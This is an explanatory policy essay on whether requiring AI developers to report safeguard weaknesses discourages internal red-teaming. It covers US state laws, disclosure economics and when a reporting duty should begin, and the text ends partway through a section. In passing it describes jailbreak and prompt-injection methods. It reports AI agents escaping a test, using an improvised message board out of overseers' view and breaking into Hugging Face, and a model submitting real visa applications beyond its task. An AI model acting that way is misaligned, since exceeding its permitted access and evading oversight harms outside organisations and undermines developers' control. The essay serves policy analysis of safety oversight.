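# Whether mandatory reporting of discovered safeguard weaknesses discourages internal red-teaming

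## Internal red-teaming and the duty to report what it finds

Internal red-teaming is a developer's own effort to make its AI system or its safeguards fail, so that it finds the weak points before others do. Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Policy researchers want to extend those laws to events that did no harm and, in some proposals, to safeguard failures. Critics answer that requiring companies to report what they find rewards them for not finding it. Who is right depends on what red-teaming reveals that nothing else would, and on how much of that developers must already report.

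### Safeguards and silent failure

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, and developers normally use several at once. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. A misuse filter is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Monitoring means checking the model's activity for signs of abuse or of misbehavior by the model itself. Access limits restrict certain models or features to people the developer has vetted. A weakness is any way a safeguard fails or someone can defeat it, whether or not harm has followed.

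Some red-teaming looks like an attack. Testers disguise a forbidden request as fiction, break it into harmless-looking pieces, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. Other red-teaming is more like a routine inspection. Testers take a request that the filter should block, send it through every route customers use to reach the model, and check that the filter blocks it each time.

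Routine red-teaming matters because some safeguards fail without any outward sign. Suppose a company offers one model through its own chat website, an API for other businesses and a cloud partner, with the same misuse filter on all three. An engineer updates the software that routes the cloud partner's traffic and accidentally sends that traffic around the filter. Customers still get their answers, and the few people who now get help with a weapon do not complain. The company's dashboard still shows the filter blocking requests from the website and the API, and the drop in the weekly total is within the normal range. The company learns of the failure only weeks later, when a red-teamer tries a known bad request on each channel and the cloud version answers it.

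A silent failure is a safeguard weakness that gives no outward sign, so people find it only by looking. Most engineering faults are easier to notice. Users report a website outage within minutes, and customers complain when a filter blocks too much, but nobody complains about a filter that blocks too little until harm occurs and someone traces it back. The number of silent failures a developer knows about therefore depends heavily on how much, how skillfully and how widely it looks. A company with a short list of known weaknesses may have good safeguards or may have stopped checking, and an outsider who sees only the list cannot tell which.

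### Harmful incidents, near misses and bare weaknesses

A law might require reports of three different things that can result from the same broken filter. If someone uses the unfiltered channel to plan an attack and people are hurt, that is a harmful incident. If someone obtains the instructions but gives up, or the police step in, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the red team finds the gap and sees in the logs that nobody had used it, there is a weakness but no event.

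*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives a working definition of "incident" that covers harm events and near misses, with the caution that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A weakness alone falls outside this definition because nothing has happened, but the boundary is unclear. Three weeks with a filter switched off could be called an event that might have led to harm. It is harder to say that of a jailbreak discovered by a tester, which may have been possible since the model's release.

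Who else knows about a finding depends partly on its type. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a near miss that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In a test, one of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but it found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, but they did reach its website, so someone outside Anthropic could have noticed them. When nobody has exploited a weakness, the developer that found it is usually the only party that knows. This is why the objection that mandatory reporting discourages developers from looking for problems is raised more against a duty to report unexploited weaknesses than against a duty to report injuries.

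Developers do share some bare weaknesses voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms to share information on topics including "vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws" that could compromise AI safety or security. Little is public about how the firms use the agreement.

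### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York State Legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both take effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 only California's reporting duty is in force.

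All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three use the same definition of what a developer must report, a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
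- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

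Every category except deception requires that someone has already been harmed. If a rival stole a complete set of model weights and nobody was injured, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. The deception category requires no harm, but it covers only what a model does to its own developer, so it doesn't apply when a person defeats a misuse filter or an engineer's mistake stops the filter from running. It also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A red team that tests whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and finds that it does, has nothing to report under this category. If a model did the same thing unprompted during a test of something else, the category might apply if its other conditions were met.

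None of the three laws generally requires a developer to report a safeguard weakness alone, and a company normally does not have to report a silent failure that its red-teamers catch before anyone exploits it. Whether mandatory reporting of weaknesses discourages red-teaming is therefore a question about proposed extensions. SB 53 is not proof that such reporting is harmless or harmful, because it mostly does not require it.

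The deadlines and penalties are stricter in the two newer laws.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
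| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the California agency must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. The New York and Illinois agencies must do the same from 2028 and 2029, respectively.

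A few other provisions come closer to covering safeguard weaknesses, though they don't require developers to report each one. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, by default every three months. The summary could reveal a weak safeguard, but only if an assessment found it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that this kind of design is risky, because a company whose reporting obligation arises only from a risk assessment, with no minimum standard for the assessment, has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance from 2028, which neither California nor New York does (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts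 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Knowledge of a weakness can change a developer's legal position even without a reporting duty. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, so if a developer promises in its framework to filter every channel, an unfiltered channel may already be a violation, whether or not anyone has noticed. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that describes its filter as universal without knowing about a gap can reasonably claim that exception, but once its red team finds the gap, it can no longer repeat the statement in good faith. Developers may therefore already have some of the incentive not to look for weaknesses that critics attribute to a reporting duty, though its strength would depend on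 how often state attorneys general bring such cases.

New York came close to adopting a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to disclose a "safety incident", a term that included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, from the law firm Hunton. The failure had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no harm had to follow. On a natural reading, the bill would have covered the dead filter on the cloud channel if the company judged the gap serious enough. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, and the amended act repealed the old text and adopted California's four categories. The legislature also authorized the new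 office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could widen its rules without another vote.

### The European Union and the federal government

The European Union has its own duty to report serious AI incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It adds that California officials placed the incident below their own reporting threshold. The notification does not establish how far the EU duty extends, since a company may report out of caution. Kara criticizes the EU regime for not requiring developers, after reporting, to submit to an independent external investigation or to routinely share what they learned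 with the rest of the industry.

As of September 2026, US federal law imposed no general duty to report weaknesses found in internal testing. Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that a company discovering alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless, for example, it involves a data breach or affects investors. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that misrepresented its safety by concealing known weaknesses.

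The position began to shift in October, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. By early November, when Hoefer described these steps, the process looked more like a firm expectation than a reporting duty backed by penalties.

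Its terms still cover more than those of the state laws. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An agent that escapes its test environment could count as either, even without injuries or deception. Much of what red-teamers find would not count. For example, the agencies do not treat an episode as a control incident if an adversary directs the agent's actions, such as by planting instructions in its input. The task force's remit is broader and includes jailbreaks, so Michael's process might cover them, depending on how he designs it.

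### GovAI's proposal

Kara's brief for GovAI is the fullest of the recent proposals to extend these regimes. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause before release, during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara recommends this because, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements. The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and for rules that specify what data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent, and make developers plan their fixes and show that they carried them out. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests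 piloting safe harbors, rules that shield those who report from some consequences.

Taken literally, none of this makes a weakness alone reportable, because a near miss is still an event. But red-teaming happens during evaluations. If a tester jailbreaks a live product and receives working instructions for a weapon, a regulator might well class this as a near miss, while the company would call it a successful test. The distinction does not matter under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one, but it would matter a great deal under a near-miss rule that covers evaluations, and its drafters would have to settle the question.

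Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on whatever information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, which they say could include information that "demonstrates safety and security failures." A silent failure that red-teamers found and nobody had exploited could meet that test.

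## The argument that a reporting duty discourages looking

Kara's proposal would make developers report some of what their red teams find, and Arnold and Llerena's would do so to a greater extent. The main objection is that such a duty would lead developers to find fewer weaknesses. A developer usually learns of a silent failure only by looking for one, so if finding it creates an obligation, the developer has a reason to look less. This can happen without bad faith if the manager who sets the red-teaming budget treats the consequences of a report as a drawback of red-teaming.

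### The four premises

The argument concerns search effort, meaning how much, how skillfully and how widely a developer looks for weaknesses in its safeguards. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The duty to report begins when the developer knows of a weakness.
2. A report costs the developer something, such as sanctions, lawsuits, bad publicity or delay.
3. The developer chooses its own search effort, and outsiders cannot see what it chose.
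4. For some searches that would otherwise be worth doing, the expected cost of reporting outweighs what the developer gains by knowing.

The conclusion is that the developer drops those searches and finds fewer weaknesses than it would without the duty.

Premise 1 describes most of the laws and bills accurately. The deadlines in the state laws all depend on what the developer knows. The trade publication PYMNTS describes a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give companies seven days from discovery to report certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. A legislature could instead hold developers responsible for what a competent developer would have known, even if they didn't know it. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois is slightly closer to this, but a developer has no grounds for such a belief about a silent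 failure until somebody tests for it.

How much reporting harms a company is more open to dispute. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), list legal liability, closer regulatory scrutiny, damage to reputation and competitive disadvantage as reasons AI companies may keep quiet about harmful outcomes. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adds that companies worry about leaks from agencies with poor security, and that some test results could be illegal to produce. For example, a tester who prompts a model into inferring classified nuclear information might face criminal penalties, although the legal questions are new.

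One reply is that lawmakers can reduce the burden and risk of reporting. California's reports are short and exempt from public-records requests, and its fines punish a failure to report, not the incident itself. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. However, the state may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that few systems are meant both to teach an industry about safety and to punish the companies responsible, because the prospect of fines deters the reports the industry would learn from.

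Premise 3 is weaker if an independent auditor can read the developer's test logs and budgets. The audits planned in Illinois may allow this. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, would also combine incident reporting with audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But an auditor can count tests more easily than judge whether the testers tried the attacks most likely to work.

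As for premise 4, knowing about a weakness is often very valuable. An undiscovered weakness stays unfixed, and if an attacker exploits it, the developer faces the harm and probably has to file a report as well. How much this matters depends on how likely someone outside the company is to find the weakness anyway.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A developer is considering a red-teaming campaign that costs $0.4 million and has a 20% chance of finding a weakness. Finding one is worth $5 million to the developer, because the weakness can be fixed before anyone exploits it. Without a reporting duty, the expected benefit is 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million. That exceeds the cost, so the developer runs the campaign.

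Now suppose a law makes the developer report any weakness it finds, and each report costs $4 million in legal work, delay and bad publicity. A finding is then worth only $1 million, and the expected gain from the campaign falls to 0.2 × 1 = $0.2 million. The campaign no longer pays for itself, so the developer cancels it.

In general, a campaign is worth running if *p* × (*B* − *R*) > *c*, where *p* is the chance of finding a weakness, *B* the benefit of finding it, *R* the cost of reporting it and *c* the cost of the campaign. With the figures above, the developer runs the campaign as long as a report costs less than $3 million.

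The duty mainly discourages expensive searches that are unlikely to succeed. A campaign with the same cost and benefit needed an 8% chance of success to be worthwhile before the law, and it needs 40% afterward. The developer therefore gives up searches such as a hunt for a kind of attack nobody has tried, but keeps most cheap routine checks. If sending a known bad request through every channel costs $2,000, it is still worth doing when the chance of finding a gap is above 0.2%.

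Even if a report costs $4 million, this developer would want to know about the weakness if someone told it for free. The only reason it doesn't search is that searching costs too much for the reward that remains, and a $0.3 million grant toward the campaign would change its decision. If a report cost more than $5 million, the developer would be better off not knowing and would have a reason to turn down even a free test.

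People sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act, as *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) notes. The paper tested whether four AI models would look up safety evidence before acting. When they didn't, the reason was more often the effort of retrieving it and the effect on their payoffs than the duties that knowing would bring. This is weak evidence about companies, whose managers, unlike the models, face lawyers and regulators.

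### Polinsky and Shavell's model

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models the argument mathematically for companies that sell risky products. Each firm makes a different product, which has some expected harm to customers, *h*. At first nobody knows *h*, but a firm can pay to find out, and the price of testing varies from firm to firm. Customers buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect to suffer, and they cannot tell whether a firm has tested. The model first assumes that firms are not liable for the harm.

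Suppose the law requires any firm that knows the harm *h* its product causes to publish that figure. Customers who see no figure conclude that the firm has not tested, and they assume its product causes average harm. Testing still benefits the firm, because once it knows *h* it can set its price to match. The gain is E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), the firm's average profit when it knows the harm minus its profit when customers assume the average harm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this gain is always positive.

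If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Customers realize this and assume that a silent firm's product is riskier than average. They do not assume the worst, because they cannot tell a firm with a bad result from one that never tested. In an earlier model by the economist Sanford Grossman, every firm knew its own quality, and the best of the silent firms always gained by disclosing. Each disclosure made the remaining silent firms look worse, until all had disclosed. The presence of untested firms stops this process.

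More firms test when they are allowed to keep the results private, for two reasons. A bad result does less damage if the firm doesn't have to reveal it. Not testing also hurts a firm more, because customers suspect an untested firm of hiding a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell use numerical examples to show that society can be better or worse off when firms test more but can hide bad results. In two of the examples, 90% of customers value a product at 5 and the other 10% at 7, its harm is either 4 or 6, and making it costs nothing. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest. The two examples differ only in the share of products that have the lower harm.

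| Share of products with the lower harm | Disclosure rule | Value of testing to a firm | Who tests | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Mandatory | 0.175 | Nobody | 0.150 |
| 25% | Voluntary | 0.218 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.163 |
| 80% | Mandatory | 0.22 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 80% | Voluntary | 0.53 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.70 |

When only a quarter of products are the safer kind, most customers avoid an untested product. Under mandatory disclosure, a test would add 0.175 to a firm's expected profit, slightly less than the 0.2 that even a cheap test costs, so no firm tests. The right to stay silent raises the gain to 0.218, and firms with cheap tests go ahead. A quarter of them learn that their product is the safer kind and announce it, and customers who would have stayed away buy it. When 80% of products are the safer kind, the same firms test under both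 rules, but allowing silence leads some customers to buy products that harm them more than the products are worth.

Polinsky and Shavell found no simple general condition that determines which rule is better. They show that a disclosure duty reduces testing in this setting and that the reduction can be harmful enough to make the duty a mistake, but not how often that happens.

More testing isn't always good. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can give people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to have too little incentive to test for product risks, because a firm cannot capture all the benefit its customers get from better information. If demand is linear, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much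 to the firm as to society.

The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will receive full compensation, so they don't care how risky the product is, and disclosure affects neither sales nor profits. Firms still have a reason to test because they pay for the harm. They set prices to reflect what they learn, so both good and bad findings affect what people buy. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. To avoid liability, firms in the model always take proper care, so they never pay, and the results are the same as with no liability.

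### How well the model fits AI developers

Several of the model's assumptions hold for AI. Red-teaming costs money, and a developer's silence could mean it found nothing or did not look. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state has some chance of finding out what a firm knows, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. State attorneys general have similar powers, and employees can report concerns under the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

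In the model, the people at risk are the customers, which fits AI badly. If someone uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used it. Other customers have little reason to leave over a danger to strangers, so the market pressure that drives the model is weak. The reports in question also go to a government agency in confidence, so they hurt the company more through regulators, lawsuits and leaks than through lost sales. The basic argument still holds, because any harm that depends on finding something makes looking less attractive.

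The model also leaves out repairs. In the basic version, a firm cannot make its product safer, and in the version with liability, it must decide how much care to take before it learns the risk. AI developers red-team largely to fix what they find. Quietly repairing a weakness still makes the public safer, so a rule that allows silence has an advantage for AI that it lacks in the model. But the chance to make repairs also makes searching more valuable to the developer. That value is the $5 million in the invented example, and the higher it is, the less likely a reporting duty is to change the decision to search.

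In the model, voluntary disclosure benefits society because more good news about product safety comes out. Red teams rarely produce such news. A manufacturer can test its product and prove that it is safe, but a red team that finds no weakness has shown only that its own attempts failed. The case for letting AI developers stay silent therefore depends almost entirely on their fixing the weaknesses they find.

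In the model, strict liability makes disclosure rules irrelevant, but they would still matter for AI. Although strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to find weaknesses before anyone exploited them, reports would still bring regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity, and damages for a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owned. Developers may also not face strict liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many frontier AI companies may be open to negligence claims, since courts may treat voluntary safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Under negligence, the model's main result, that a disclosure duty reduces testing, still holds.

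The model leaves out the fact that, in a real negligence case, a record showing that a company knew of a weakness and left it open would help a plaintiff prove carelessness. This gives developers another reason not to look, beyond those they already have under the state laws, and a duty to send the record to the state would strengthen these reasons.

### Searching less, searching safely and keeping no record

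A developer that wants fewer reportable findings can search less. It can cancel campaigns, give testers less time or leave red-team jobs unfilled. This doesn't break any reporting law, although it might breach a promise in the company's own safety framework. An auditor could also see the change in budgets and staff numbers.

A subtler response is to search only where there is little to find. The developer keeps its red team on safeguards it has already tested many times and away from new products and unusual attacks. This can be profitable because the company can show clean results to customers. Suppose, with invented figures again, that retesting a mature filter costs $0.1 million and has a 2% chance of finding a weakness, and that a clean result is worth $0.2 million. Under the reporting duty described above, the expected gain is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1, or about $0.22 million, which is more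 than the test costs. The developer therefore runs this test and cancels the more useful campaign, and the total number of tests might not fall.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar pressure on outside evaluators, who may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions because of legal risk. It suggests protecting them from liability for work within an agreed scope. An in-house team may be under more pressure, since the company that would face the consequences of a report also pays the testers and chooses their targets.

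The developer could also search as widely as before and write nothing down. Testers would describe what they found in a meeting, and engineers would fix it without opening a ticket. Unlike the other two responses, this one breaks the law, because the duty covers any weakness the developer knows about, recorded or not. It is also bad engineering, because without a record nobody can check after the next software update whether the weakness has come back.

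Whether concealment pays depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that in the invented example exposure costs the developer the usual $4 million plus a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53. If the chance of exposure is *d*, running the campaign and hiding any finding has an expected value of 0.2 × (5 − 5*d*) − 0.4 = 0.6 − *d* million dollars. This is better than canceling the campaign if *d* is below 60%. With a $10 million fine, the figure in the earlier version of SB 53, the limit falls to about 21%. Above the limit, the developer stops searching, because searching and reporting would still lose it $0.2 million on average.

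Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same trade-off in a more general model, in which an inspector sometimes catches and fines firms that hide bad test results. Stricter enforcement makes firms more honest about the tests they run but also leads them to run fewer. The best fine may therefore be below the maximum, and letting some concealment go unpunished can be better than enforcing disclosure perfectly or not requiring it.

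Dahm and colleagues also identify a "confidence effect" that could matter for AI. When inspectors find nothing hidden, the public trusts a silent firm more, so inspections benefit a firm that never tested. But in most of the examples they tried, enforcement left society better off.

A company may also avoid reporting without testing less or keeping its findings secret, by recording everything and classifying the findings as something the law does not cover.

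### Arnold and Llerena's version

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more than they do now, but they apply this argument to AI in their July 2026 article. They warn about reporting duties that depend on risk assessments with no required minimum.

The design is weak because the duty applies to work the company can choose not to do. The summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers have this weakness. A developer that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarize, unless its own framework commits it to an assessment. A developer that put one employee on the assessment for two days can still file a summary, and will probably have less bad news to report than one that ran a three-month campaign.

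An earlier federal proposal had the same problem. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supported the plan in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and asked for wording that would cover "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, among other dangers. That phrase, taken from the executive order behind the proposal, would have required nothing of a company that had run no such tests. METR also listed measurements the bureau could request, including how often jailbreaks extracted harmful biological information. If the bureau had required every developer to make those measurements, developers could not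 have avoided reporting by not testing.

Arnold and Llerena's main remedy is to set minimum requirements for the assessments. They also want to reduce the downsides of reporting for companies, for instance by allowing anonymous or combined reports, so that the government can learn about problems "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues." They favor reports at regular intervals, noting an argument from METR and others that this removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a model's release.

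Polinsky and Shavell agree about minimum requirements in principle. If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, they write, it should require disclosure, because the duty could no longer reduce testing. But regulators rarely know enough to do that, and their rules leave gaps. US bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers must test how their product withstands a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A reporting duty can still discourage firms from testing beyond what is required. Minimum requirements for red-teaming would leave similar gaps, and they would go out of date sooner, because testers and attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

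## What counts as a discovery, and how findings can be defined away

A developer that runs every test a regulator requires may still have little to report. A test result becomes a report only after someone reads it, sees that it points to a weakness and decides that the law covers it. The developer can stop at any of these steps without hiding anything, and the wording of the law affects where it benefits from stopping.

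### Four stages of discovery

Reporting laws usually treat discovery as a single moment that starts a clock, such as California's 15 days. In practice, a company tends to learn about a silent failure in stages. With the cloud channel whose traffic bypasses the misuse filter, they might go like this:

1. The company has the data. Its logs show that the filter has blocked nothing on the cloud channel for three weeks, but nobody has read them.
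2. Someone notices an anomaly. An engineer sees the zero and assumes that the dashboard is broken.
3. Someone recognizes a weakness. A red-teamer sends a known bad request through the channel, gets an answer and works out that the filter isn't running.
4. Someone recognizes that the weakness is reportable. A lawyer compares the facts with the law and concludes that the company must tell the regulator.

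Weeks or months can separate these stages. OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own existing test logs, where it found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, described the search to California legislators on August 10, 2026, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

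OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows similar gaps inside one company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairs, and cybersecurity tests later resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. A security alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

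If California's law had covered these events from the start, a 15-day deadline counted from late May would have expired by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. A deadline counted from July 5 would have expired on July 20, and one counted from July 20 would have expired on August 4, both after the break-in. A lawmaker who wants the earliest date has to specify whose knowledge counts. If one team's observation is enough, the company has a reason to make its teams pass on what they see, whereas if its leaders must know, poor internal communication delays the duty to report.

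Outsiders have trouble checking such dates. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, study how the agents behaved. But according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

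### Where a duty could start

A legislature can attach the reporting duty to any of the four stages. Its choice determines what the regulator gets and how the developer can avoid the duty.

| The duty starts when the developer | What the regulator receives | What the developer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| has the data | Potentially everything in the logs | Keeping fewer logs |
| notices an anomaly | Early warnings, many of them false alarms | Setting alarms to go off less often |
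| recognizes a weakness | Mostly genuine findings | Leaving anomalies unexplained |
| recognizes that the weakness is reportable | Only what the developer accepts that the law covers | Reading the law narrowly, or not reading it |

A reporting duty that began when a developer had the data would do most to encourage searching, since leaving logs unread would be no excuse. It would also be the most burdensome. John Lindsay, who works on security engagement at OpenAI, told the legislators that the company's outside advisers were going through billions of agent actions. AI systems can reduce that burden by reading the logs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff to the agents' activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was not running monitors on those tests. This duty would need rules on what developers must record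 and keep, which GovAI recommends for other reasons.

If the duty to report began with an anomaly, false alarms could overwhelm the regulator. Arnold and Llerena suggest a way to manage this when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. The developer would first send a simple notice, then a thorough report after resolving the incident or when officials asked for one. A short notice takes little effort, so the developer has less reason to avoid detecting anomalies, though it still has some reason if a notice can lead to an investigation.

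The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois falls between noticing an anomaly and recognizing a weakness. It depends on the facts the developer has, so the developer cannot delay the duty to report by declining to draw a conclusion. The engineer who saw three weeks of zeros might already have had enough facts to meet the standard.

### The nuclear regulator's rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, distinguishes between two kinds of failure to report in section 2.2.1 of its Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025). If a licensee was unaware of the condition or event, the agency will not normally cite it for a violation. If the licensee knew the facts but didn't realize that it had to report them, the agency normally will. Because this is a policy and not a regulation, the agency may depart from it when circumstances justify doing so.

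Excusing plants that were unaware of a fault can discourage them from looking for one. Suppose a backup pump has a hidden fault. The NRC would not normally cite a plant for failing to report the fault if it never tested the pump and didn't know, but a plant that tests the pump, finds the fault and doesn't report it can expect a citation. If the reporting rule were the only rule, the plant would lower its risk of a citation by not testing the pump.

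Other rules for nuclear plants close much of this gap. The NRC can take action over the faulty pump itself, whether or not the plant knew about it. If a rule required the test, skipping it is a separate violation. The agency also counts "careless disregard" for requirements as willful, which can make a violation more serious. None of this applies to a plant that fails to look where no rule requires it to. AI developers are mostly in that position, because the state laws set no general standard for how well a safeguard must work, beyond holding large developers to the frameworks they publish.

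An alternative is to hold companies responsible for what they should have known, but that could also discourage searching. Suppose a red team finds a jailbreak in November that has worked since the model's release in March. Under the NRC's approach, the duty to report begins in November. Under a should-have-known rule, the state could argue that competent testing would have found the jailbreak in March and that the report is eight months late. Developers would then risk a charge of late reporting whenever they found an old weakness, which gives them a reason not to look. But the rule would also punish developers that never looked if someone else exposed the weakness, which gives them a reason to search. Which effect is stronger depends on how often others expose weaknesses.

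The NRC's refusal to excuse a plant that misjudged its duty is easier to defend. A company can easily learn what the law requires, and if ignorance were an excuse, it would benefit from leaving its staff untrained and not consulting its lawyers. The refusal also makes labels matter less, because a plant that knew the facts cannot avoid its duty by having called them something else at the time.

This works best when the reporting rule describes observable facts. If a law told developers to report any misuse filter that was off for more than an hour, a regulator would need to prove only that the company knew the filter was off. If the law covered any filter failure that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the company could answer that it knew about the failure but judged the increase in risk immaterial. The regulator would then have to show that this judgment was wrong, which is much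 harder.

When a plant fails to report something, the penalty also depends on the significance of the matter and the circumstances, apart from specific examples listed in the NRC's policy. The NRC may treat a late report more leniently than a missing one. Even accidental failures to report concern the agency, because its oversight depends on complete and timely records.

### How a company can define a finding away

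A developer can fully understand a weakness and still describe it as something the law does not cover. There are four main ways to do this, and the description can be honest in each case.

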